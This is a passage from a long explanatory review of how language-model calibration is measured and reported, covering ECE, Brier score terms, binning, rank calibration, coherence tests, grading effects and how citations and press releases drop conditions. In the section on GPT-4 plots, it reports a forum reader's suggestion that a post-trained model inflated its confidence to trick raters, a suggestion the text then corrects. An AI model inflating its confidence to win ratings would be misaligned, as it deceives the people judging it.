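ECE is the better metric here, because the model's answers at 90% confidence are wrong more often than those at 60%. But ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also notes, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the signed gap alongside it.

On a multiple-choice test, the result also depends on which options count. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 97% and each of the other three 1%, and 70% of its choices are right. On the chosen answers alone, the ECE is 0.97 minus 0.70, or 0.27. Each rejected option has a probability of 1% but turns out to be right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.09. Over all four options, the ECE is

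$$\frac{0.27 + 3 \times 0.09}{4} = 0.135$$

Counting every option has halved the error. On a ten-option test, it would cut the error to a fifth.

OpenAI counted all four answer options when it measured GPT-4's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues included every option in their calibration charts but only the most likely one in their ECE, so the charts and the ECE measure different things. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted all four, but, as noted earlier, their figures probably cover only the chosen answers. Counting every option makes sense for some uses, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives the example of a doctor who cares about the second and third most likely diagnoses. Someone who sees only a chatbot's chosen answers needs the calibration error for those answers.

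Calibration and discrimination can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. The first assigns 75% confidence to every answer, so its ECE is zero, but a user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. The second assigns 100% confidence to its correct answers and 90% to its wrong ones. It is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.225, but a user who rejected every answer below 100% would never accept a wrong one.

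### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is 0.1875 for the model that always says 75% and 0.2025 for the one that separates its answers perfectly. Lower is better, so it slightly favours the uninformative model. To see why, group the answers by confidence. Let $n_b$ of the $n$ answers have confidence $c_b$, let $a_b$ be the share of these that are right, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

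$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first term is a squared relative of ECE. The second grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The last depends only on how many answers are right, and equals the score for stating the overall accuracy every time. (Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.)

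| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | $a(1-a)$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Says 100% if right, 90% if wrong | 0.2025 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.2025 |

Replacing "90%" with "0%" in the second model's output would remove all its miscalibration and bring its Brier score to zero. Relabelling like this can't help the first model, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

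*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of this contrast in real data. The models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Sampling agreement had a worse ECE than recalibrated stated confidence, but its discrimination term was twice as large (0.064 against 0.032), and it had the best Brier score, 0.147. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy, rarely rising above 50%. Even with perfect calibration, its Brier score would have been about 0.17.

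You can't tell from a Brier score alone which of its terms produced it. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.419, but its Brier score there, 0.196, was nearly its best in any language other than English. It got most of the Chinese questions wrong, which makes the last term small. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, here 0.176, so almost all of the 0.196 came from miscalibration. A model that always gave 73% confidence and was right 73% of the time would have almost the same Brier score but an ECE of zero.

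### Variants of calibration error

Papers that report a "calibration error" calculate it in different ways:

| Source | Calibration error | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Absolute gaps, ten equal-count bins | Root-mean-square error, Brier score, AUROC |
| Tian and colleagues | Binned gaps, possibly squared | ECE and Brier score after temperature scaling, accuracy against coverage |
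| Nakkiran and colleagues | Smoothed gaps, no bins | Accuracy |
| Phan and colleagues | Root-mean-square gaps | Accuracy |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Absolute gaps, ten equal-width bins | Brier score |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Absolute gaps, ten equal-width bins | Signed gap, Brier score, smoothed ECE |

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When a model is confident, most of its answers fall into the top one or two bins, leaving the others nearly empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers. It sets the number of bins with a formula, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions.

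The number of bins matters because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. With two bins, split at 50%, every answer in the first worked example falls into the upper bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 75%, so the ECE drops from 0.20 to zero.

In practice, the number of bins usually has a small effect on ECE. *Beyond the Final Layer* recalculated Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English with 10 to 25 bins, and it stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. The number of bins can matter more for stated confidence, because models use so few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated values were 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move many answers into a different bin. Using bins with equal numbers of answers doesn't solve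 this, since it may separate answers with the same stated confidence. Giving each stated value its own bin would avoid both problems.

The choice of bins seldom makes a badly calibrated model look good, but it can change which of two similar methods scores better. The definition of the gap between confidence and accuracy can matter more. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* tested a repair that replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin. On a large image-recognition test, the repair cut the ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When calculated separately for each kind of object, the error fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Ordinary ECE overstates the improvement because the repair removes almost exactly the gaps that ECE measures.

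Squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy gives more weight to large ones. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 90% of its answers and off by 50 percentage points on the rest, the average absolute gap is 0.05, the average squared gap is 0.025, and the root-mean-square gap is 0.158. A paper could report any of these as its calibration error. The absolute and root-mean-square versions agree only when the gap is the same size in every bin. They should be close for the oldest models on Humanity's Last Exam, which were overconfident by more than 80 points, but could differ a lot for newer models with more varied confidence.

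Smoothed ECE removes the hard edges between bins. A model might assign 50.1% confidence to every answer it gets right and 49.9% to every answer it gets wrong, with equal numbers of each. Its ECE is 0.499 if a bin edge lies at 50%, but zero if both values fall in the same bin. Smoothed ECE averages each answer's error with the errors of answers at similar confidence, so it is close to zero in this case.

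Nakkiran and colleagues set the width of this averaging at 0.05, which makes their results roughly comparable with an ECE that uses bins of that width. This choice slightly weakens the theoretical guarantee, which relates the smoothed error to the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. The smoothed error is at least that distance minus 0.05 and at most 21 times that distance. In the 50% example, the distance is only 0.001, since changing the confidence of every answer to 50% would be enough.

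### Small samples and high accuracy

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of exactly zero. Suppose it answers 200 questions with confidences near 80%, sorted into ten bins of 20. On average 16 answers in a bin will be right, but any one bin might have 14 or 18. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin is about 7 percentage points on average. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so they don't cancel across bins, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. With 2,000 questions in ten bins, it would get about 0.02.

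Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images and 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which have no real error for the noise to offset. They also found that equal-count bins are less biased than equal-width ones, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. ECE can be too high with too many bins, because each holds too few answers, or too low with too few bins, because opposite errors cancel.

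GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on 1,000 trivia questions may be hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.017 by chance if its answers fell evenly into five bins near 90% confidence. But sampling noise can't explain an ECE of 0.4 on a test of that size.

There are several corrections to standard ECE. Roelofs and colleagues' method uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For seven of ten image classifiers, it led to the same choice of recalibration method as a more careful estimate of the true error, compared with three of ten for standard ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the accuracy at each confidence level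 on some of the questions and measures the error on others, so poor estimates tend to lower the measured error rather than inflate it.

High accuracy can also hide overconfidence, because the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its error rate. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can therefore produce a deceptively low ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.05, the largest gap possible at that accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 70% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, but that is only a quarter of the 0.40 possible at its accuracy.

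When confidence is always near 100%, the number of bins does not affect ECE. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing one token after another. The model's average confidence on grade-school mathematics was 0.98, and its ECE was 0.610 under all six binning schemes tested.

Accuracy affects the Brier score too. Yang and colleagues show that at a fixed confidence, the score changes linearly with accuracy. If a model always reports 90% confidence, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its Brier score by 0.008, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

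### Temperature scaling and the two AUCs

Tian and colleagues report calibration before and after temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on a fifth of the questions and measured the error on the rest. On SciQ, the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence was 0.201 before scaling and 0.084 after. The larger error applies to anyone who reads the model's percentages as given. A developer could get the smaller one by fitting a temperature on graded questions of the same kind. Scaling doesn't always help. The ECE of GPT-3.5's P(True) on SciQ only fell from 0.312 to 0.309, and that of GPT-4's stated confidence on TriviaQA got slightly worse.

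Temperature scaling of a single confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. But the "AUC" in Tian and colleagues' tables is a different metric, the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers. To draw the curve, one measures accuracy on only the most confident answers, then measures it again as less confident answers are added, until all are included.

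This area depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If confidence is uninformative, AUROC is 0.5 but the area equals the accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90. If confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the area is $a - a\ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so a model that is right 40% of the time scores only 0.77. GPT-4 scores 0.462 on TruthfulQA with sampling agreement as the confidence measure. That would mean worse than random ordering if it were an AUROC, but here it mostly reflects low accuracy.

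The verdict on Tian and colleagues' best-known comparison depends on which of these measures is used. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its sampling agreement, but sampling agreement had the better Brier score after temperature scaling (0.077 against 0.084) and the larger area under the curve (0.950 against 0.937). Claude 1 and Llama 2 show the same reversal on TriviaQA. Accuracy may explain some of the reversal, since the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single guess.

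### Judging only the order

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose dropping the requirement that 80% should mean 80%. Under their criterion, rank-calibration, higher confidence only has to go with better answers on average. To measure the error, they sort answers into equal-count bins, rank the bins once by confidence and once by quality, and average the differences between the two rankings. In symbols, if $r(C)$ is the average quality of answers with confidence $C$, and $C'$ is the confidence of another randomly drawn answer, the error is

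$$\mathbb{E}_C\,\Bigl|\Pr\bigl(r(C') \ge r(C)\bigr) - \Pr\bigl(C' \ge C\bigr)\Bigr|$$

In the earlier post-training example, answers that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time get sharpened confidences of 0.73, 0.97 and 0.999. With equal numbers of each, the ECE is about 0.12, but the rank-calibration error is zero because the more confident answers are right more often. Huang and colleagues prove that a score with zero rank-calibration error can be turned into a perfectly calibrated confidence by relabelling its values. They also prove that for any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its ECE, so little can be inferred about one error from the other.

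Ranks can also be used to compare scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning and can exceed 100. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the rank-calibration error was 0.038 for a score based on the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.151 for one based on how much the sampled answers differed. But two bins in the wrong order count the same whether their accuracies differ by 1 percentage point or 50, and the metric doesn't measure how often answers given with 97% confidence are correct.

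### Judging coherence

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) introduces CoherenceBench, a set of tests for whether a model's confidences could all belong to one consistent set of beliefs. One test pairs a two-step question, such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?", with an easier version that supplies the author's name. By the paper's rule, a model shouldn't be more confident on the full question than on the easier one.

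A Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters broke the rule on 31% of questions when the researchers measured its confidence by agreement among 16 samples. Its stated confidence broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, but this isn't evidence of coherence, because stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, and two confidences of 100% can't be in the wrong order. When the model stated its confidence in each of the different answers it had sampled for a question, the total averaged about 600%, when it should have been no more than 100%.

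The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. A model may wrongly believe that a famous writer wrote the novel, and be 95% confident of the author's birthplace because it knows where that writer was born. When the question names the real author, whom the model hardly knows, it can only guess, so its confidence falls even though its mistaken beliefs were consistent. Sampling noise can add more violations, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate of each confidence. The paper also allows that the spread of a model's samples may not represent its beliefs.

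The main experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that the usual confidence measures appear well calibrated. On SimpleQA, the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778 for stated confidence, 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for sampling agreement. A smaller comparison shows more clearly why one metric isn't enough. After extra training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the calibration error of Llama 3.1 70B's sampling agreement improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance.

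Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the incoherence of a model's probabilities by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a model gives 60% to a share price rising and 60% to it not rising. Someone can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the price rises and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit against models' forecasts about stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold. The method doesn't use the outcomes, so it can be applied before anyone knows them.

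Developers can also train against such losses. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues report that penalizing Dutch books improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did. But coherence doesn't imply accuracy or calibration. A model that gives 99% to every false statement and 1% to its negation is wrong every time, yet it offers no Dutch book on those pairs. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes more modest checks: confidence should stay the same when the prompt or answer is merely reworded, and change when the answer's meaning changes. Common methods that did well on calibration or discrimination often failed these checks.

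### Grading the answers

Every metric that compares confidence with correctness depends on how answers are graded. Grading a lettered option is trivial, but a free-text answer can be right in many wordings. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right. A strict grader that rejects a quarter of the right answers, such as "Britain" when the reference answer is "United Kingdom", will measure an accuracy of 60% and find the model overconfident by 20 points. A lenient grader that accepts half of the wrong answers will measure 90% and find it underconfident by 10 points.

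Many studies have graded responses by their word overlap with a reference answer, counting a response as correct if the overlap exceeds some cutoff. The choice of cutoff can change which method of estimating confidence performs best. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the score based on token probabilities had the lowest AUROC when the cutoff was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8.

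Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested seven ways of grading answers on four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking of confidence methods changed with the grading method. Answer length was a major cause. Longer answers have lower probabilities, and some overlap measures also give them lower marks, so a long correct answer can look both uncertain and wrong. The probability method then gets credit for detecting an error in an answer that was correct. Using an answer's length as the confidence score did well under the overlap measures but came last when language models did the grading. On 450 answers, each marked by four people, the language-model graders agreed best with the human marks.

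Random grading errors do a different kind of damage. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, if a grader flips each mark with probability $p$, the measured AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

so a 10% error rate turns 0.80 into 0.74. This affects all methods alike, given enough questions. Systematic errors don't, and a researcher can exploit them. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, looked for the grader that most favoured each method. One method based on token probabilities, perplexity, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases under their reference grading and in 44% under the most favourable grader. They recommend averaging the results from several language-model graders, and found that using four roughly halved the random variation.

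Even a good language-model grader can make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if the two are the same model. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human grader, but they kept GPT-3.5 for SciQ and TruthfulQA. GPT-4 therefore graded its own TriviaQA answers, while the weaker GPT-3.5 graded GPT-4's answers on the other two sets, where GPT-4 looked much more overconfident. Those two sets were also harder for the models, and without human grades for all three, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the grader.

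## How findings lose their conditions when they are repeated

Most people encounter a calibration result in a citation, a headline or an online post, after somebody has shortened it. For example, "GPT-4's probabilities for lettered options on part of MMLU were well calibrated before post-training" easily becomes "GPT-4 is well calibrated", which is wrong about the post-trained version that the public could use.

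### Five citations of one paper

Researchers can cite Kadavath and colleagues on either side of the argument. Their base models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, while their RLHF versions looked badly miscalibrated until a temperature adjustment largely corrected the problem. Five later papers cite this work. Three have already been mentioned, and the other two are *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) and *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), in which Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues compare chatbots with people. The table shows why each paper cites the work and which conditions the citing sentence keeps.

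| Citing paper | Claim it supports with the citation | Kind of model | Kind of confidence | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* | Probabilities track accuracy | Not stated | Answer probability | Multiple choice |
| *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* | LLMs can tell which problems they can solve | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
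| Cash and colleagues | Internal confidence predicts performance | Chatbots | Token probability | Not stated |
| Michael and colleagues | LLMs may be outgrowing poor calibration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Post-training harms calibration | Base and post-trained | Next-token probability | Not stated |

Four of the five papers cite the work as a favorable finding about what models know, and one cites it as evidence that post-training damages calibration. Only Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues distinguish base models from post-trained ones. They don't mention the temperature adjustment, so the damage sounds harder to repair than it was in the original experiment.

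Cash and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' paper for a claim about chatbots, but the only chatbot-like models in that paper were the RLHF versions, which looked miscalibrated. The paper's main results are therefore not evidence for the claim. The claim may still be true, since later studies found that chat models' probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* states that LLMs can distinguish problems they can solve from problems they may fail. The closest experiments in the original paper, by Kadavath and colleagues, required extra training. They sampled 30 answers to each question and fine-tuned models to predict how many would be right. Models trained on trivia made well-calibrated predictions on new trivia questions, but their predictions on other tasks were often poorly calibrated.

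The two papers from 2026 cite Kadavath and colleagues for opposite claims. Michael and colleagues write that LLMs might overcome the overconfidence of earlier neural networks "through their increasing sophistication", while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that post-training has significantly degraded calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for both claims, since calibration improved with model size and looked worse after RLHF.

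Both teams also tested the post-trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities had similar ECEs, with stated confidence often slightly better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for the smaller model's answer probabilities and 0.513 for its stated percentages. Michael and colleagues let the models reason before answering, so the answer was often already in the text when the team measured its probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. Quoting either result as a finding about "Llama 3.1" without these conditions could mislead readers.

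Five papers are too few to show how often researchers drop such conditions. They may do so partly because the phrase "language model" has changed its meaning. When Kadavath and colleagues published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, researchers could use the phrase for a base model without explanation. Most people now know LLMs as chatbots. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that debates about LLMs need to distinguish what pretraining produces from the systems that companies deploy. The older usage may have misled later authors. This is a guess, but it would explain how they turned a result about base models into one about "LLMs" without deciding to generalize it.

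### How people read the GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training drew a lot of comment, including some misreadings. In one forum discussion, a reader assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 for an answer and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The reader therefore suggested that the post-trained model was exaggerating its confidence to trick people into rating it more highly. Paul Christiano and another commenter explained that the plots almost certainly showed probabilities from the model's output layer. The reader accepted this but still thought, for a different reason, that something was deeply wrong with RLHF.

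Elsewhere, commenters tried to explain how next-token training could teach a model to write well-calibrated percentages, although OpenAI's plots didn't show written percentages. One objected that people are badly calibrated, so a model that imitates their percentages should be too. This is a good objection, and the base Gemma model supports it, because its stated percentages were poorly calibrated.

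A popular thread went further and concluded from the same plots that it would be quite easy to stop LLMs from making things up. It argued that because GPT-4 is well calibrated, users can ask for its confidence and ignore low-confidence answers. The thread also described the post-trained model as mostly underconfident, although its main fault was overconfidence.

The proposal has several problems. The plot showing good calibration was for the base model, which the public couldn't use. It showed the probabilities the model assigned to lettered options, whereas a user who asks for confidence gets a written number. The options were also supplied, so the model never had to produce its own answer, which is when it might make one up. The underlying idea is reasonable, because rejecting answers with low probabilities does reduce errors, even in chat models, but most users never see those probabilities.

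In these exchanges, some fairly attentive readers mistook one kind of confidence for another. We can only infer whether the same mistake explains much of the wider disagreement about LLMs.

### What researchers are able to measure

The kind of confidence a study measures often depends on which company made the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its probabilities, but the company behind a closed model decides whether to reveal them. Comparing a model with its base model requires access to both, so outside researchers could not have made OpenAI's plots for GPT-4.

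Several papers describe these limits. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that the companies' programming interfaces gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities but got no usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or from o3. They report the comparison for only three of their 11 models, GPT-4o and the two Llamas.

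Access can differ even between models from one company. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models, but they also report P(True), which they define using token probabilities, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cash and colleagues, by contrast, typed every prompt by hand into the chatbots' public interfaces, where stated confidence is the obvious thing to measure.

Studies of closed chat and reasoning models mostly use stated confidence or repeated sampling, while studies of base models mostly use probabilities from open-weight models. Someone who compares a finding about ChatGPT with one about a base Llama is therefore likely to be comparing two kinds of confidence as well as two kinds of model.

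It is documented that models' internal probabilities are sometimes unavailable, but that can't explain every researcher's choice to study stated confidence. Cash and colleagues point out that a typical user wouldn't know how to get those probabilities or interpret them, which is a good reason to study stated confidence even when the probabilities are available.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,487 medical exam questions. The models consistently stated a confidence above 80%, whether they were right or wrong, with typical values from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. Their token probabilities were also high, typically 93% to 100%, but they were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers using only the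 chat window would have seen the stated confidence but not the token probabilities.

### Five experiments and a headline

In July 2025, Carnegie Mellon University announced the study by Cash and colleagues in a press release, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, whose full headline adds "Even When They're Wrong". In the paper itself, Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots' confidence judgements are about as accurate as people's.

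In five experiments between November 2023 and March 2025, the researchers gave chatbots and paid online participants the same tasks. Both groups stated their confidence in each answer and then estimated how many they had got right. In the last three experiments, both also predicted their scores in advance.

The first two experiments were about future events. Over the second half of the 2023–24 American football season, ChatGPT-3.5 picked the winner in 66.4% of games and estimated its accuracy at 67.1%. Google's Bard was right 56.7% of the time and estimated 65.7%, while the 502 human participants were slightly underconfident, getting 60.6% right and estimating 58.7%. For the 2024 Oscars, Gemini (Bard's new name) got an average of 6.13 out of nine categories right and estimated exactly that. People got an average of 3.65 right and estimated 4.29.

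The other three tasks were identifying quick sketches, answering two-option trivia questions, and answering two-option questions about life at an unnamed university. Each cell below gives the average number of right answers, then, in brackets, the prediction before the task and the estimate after it.

| | Sketches (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University questions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
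| People | 12.4 (13.1, 12.9) | 11.5 (11.2, 9.7) | 15.5 (18.0, 16.7) |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 (13.2, 16.1) | 13.8 (17.1, 17.2) | 16.3 (22.7, 22.9) |
| Gemini | 0.9 (10.0, 14.4) | 9.8 (14.8, 16.5) | 16.7 (17.8, 20.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2 (14.1, 15.1) | 19.3 (18.9, 20.3) |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2 (14.8, 13.7) | 14.1 (18.0, 17.5) |

The headline has a basis, because the chatbots were often overconfident, especially ChatGPT and Gemini. But Claude Sonnet predicted a lower score than it achieved on both of its tasks, and in the press release Bittel describes it only as less overconfident than the other chatbots. The headline also leaves out the comparison with people. In 24 comparisons of estimated and real scores, the chatbots' estimates were closer than people's in 13, equally close in four and further off in seven.

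Bittel also writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations after a task. This fits ChatGPT and Gemini in the sketching game, where Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate from 10.0 to 14.4. But on the trivia questions, people's average estimate moved away from their score and ended below the 11 they could expect to get right by guessing, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their scores. Claude Haiku's estimates also improved on the university questions.

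These estimates also differ from what most calibration studies measure. Cash and colleagues assessed calibration by comparing an estimated total with the actual total, whereas ECE uses the confidence in each answer. ChatGPT's football estimate was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but the AUROC of its confidence in individual games was 0.55, barely better than chance.

The choice of questions mattered too. The researchers wrote trivia questions whose answers would be hard to find online, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the press release, co-author Daniel Oppenheimer says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web, answered perfectly and been perfectly calibrated. Someone reading only the headline won't learn that the finding excludes questions whose answers are easy to look up.

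When the study appeared, its football data was a year and a half old and its newest data four months old. The researchers had always used the best free version available at the time. Bittel presents the long period of data collection, two years according to the release, as a strength because overconfidence appeared in successive versions. That is a fair argument about models up to early 2025. But someone who reads the headline that chatbots "remain" overconfident in late 2026 could easily take it to cover current models.

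Other retellings also emphasize overconfidence. After the paper was published, the Psychonomic Society ran an interview with two of its authors under the title *The overconfidence of LLMs*, and a science news site ran the press release as Simmons's *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an earlier poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), starts its results with ChatGPT being "well-calibrated" on football. The football result was the same in the paper, but the later titles don't reflect it.

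### Sounding sure and stating a high number

A person who calls a chatbot overconfident may mean that it is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, or that it sounds sure when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without hedging, but would give 60% if asked for its confidence. If 60% of the answers it gives that rating are right, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but most people who read the sentence would assume its confidence was much higher than 60%.

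The press release for Cash and colleagues' study mixes the two meanings of confidence. In it, Oppenheimer warns that users may not be sceptical enough because the AI "asserts the answer with confidence", which describes the tone of an answer. The experiments measured numbers that chatbots gave on request. People who argue about whether chatbots are overconfident may often be using the word in these two different senses, though this too is an inference.

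In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants judged from the wording alone, without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from answer probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia.

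With ordinary explanations, people generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On the trivia questions, the model's P(True) was somewhat underconfident, so people's trouble judging its answers didn't come from an overconfident model.

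The choice of questions may have exaggerated how much people overestimate chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence roughly evenly, which left the models right on only 50 to 63% of them. A participant who expected a chatbot to be right as often as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people found it so hard to tell which answers were wrong.

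In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the longer explanations didn't help people pick out the right answers.

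People's judgements were more accurate when the wording matched the model's own confidence, but the researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match, and didn't test it on new participants. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. UC Irvine (2025) announced that such tools "can be trained" to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty, but the researchers had changed only the prompts.

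A chatbot could instead show its confidence as a number, but people may not read it as intended. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this using interviews, a survey and an experiment conducted in 2025. In their survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Many users therefore rarely see the stated confidence that many calibration studies measure.

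In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were marked as high or low confidence, shown as 85% or 30% in the version with percentages. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the mark affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. Each person saw only one answer and had nothing at stake, so the marks might have more influence on someone who uses a chatbot every day.

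Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" is likely to check too little, even if exactly 85% of such answers are right.
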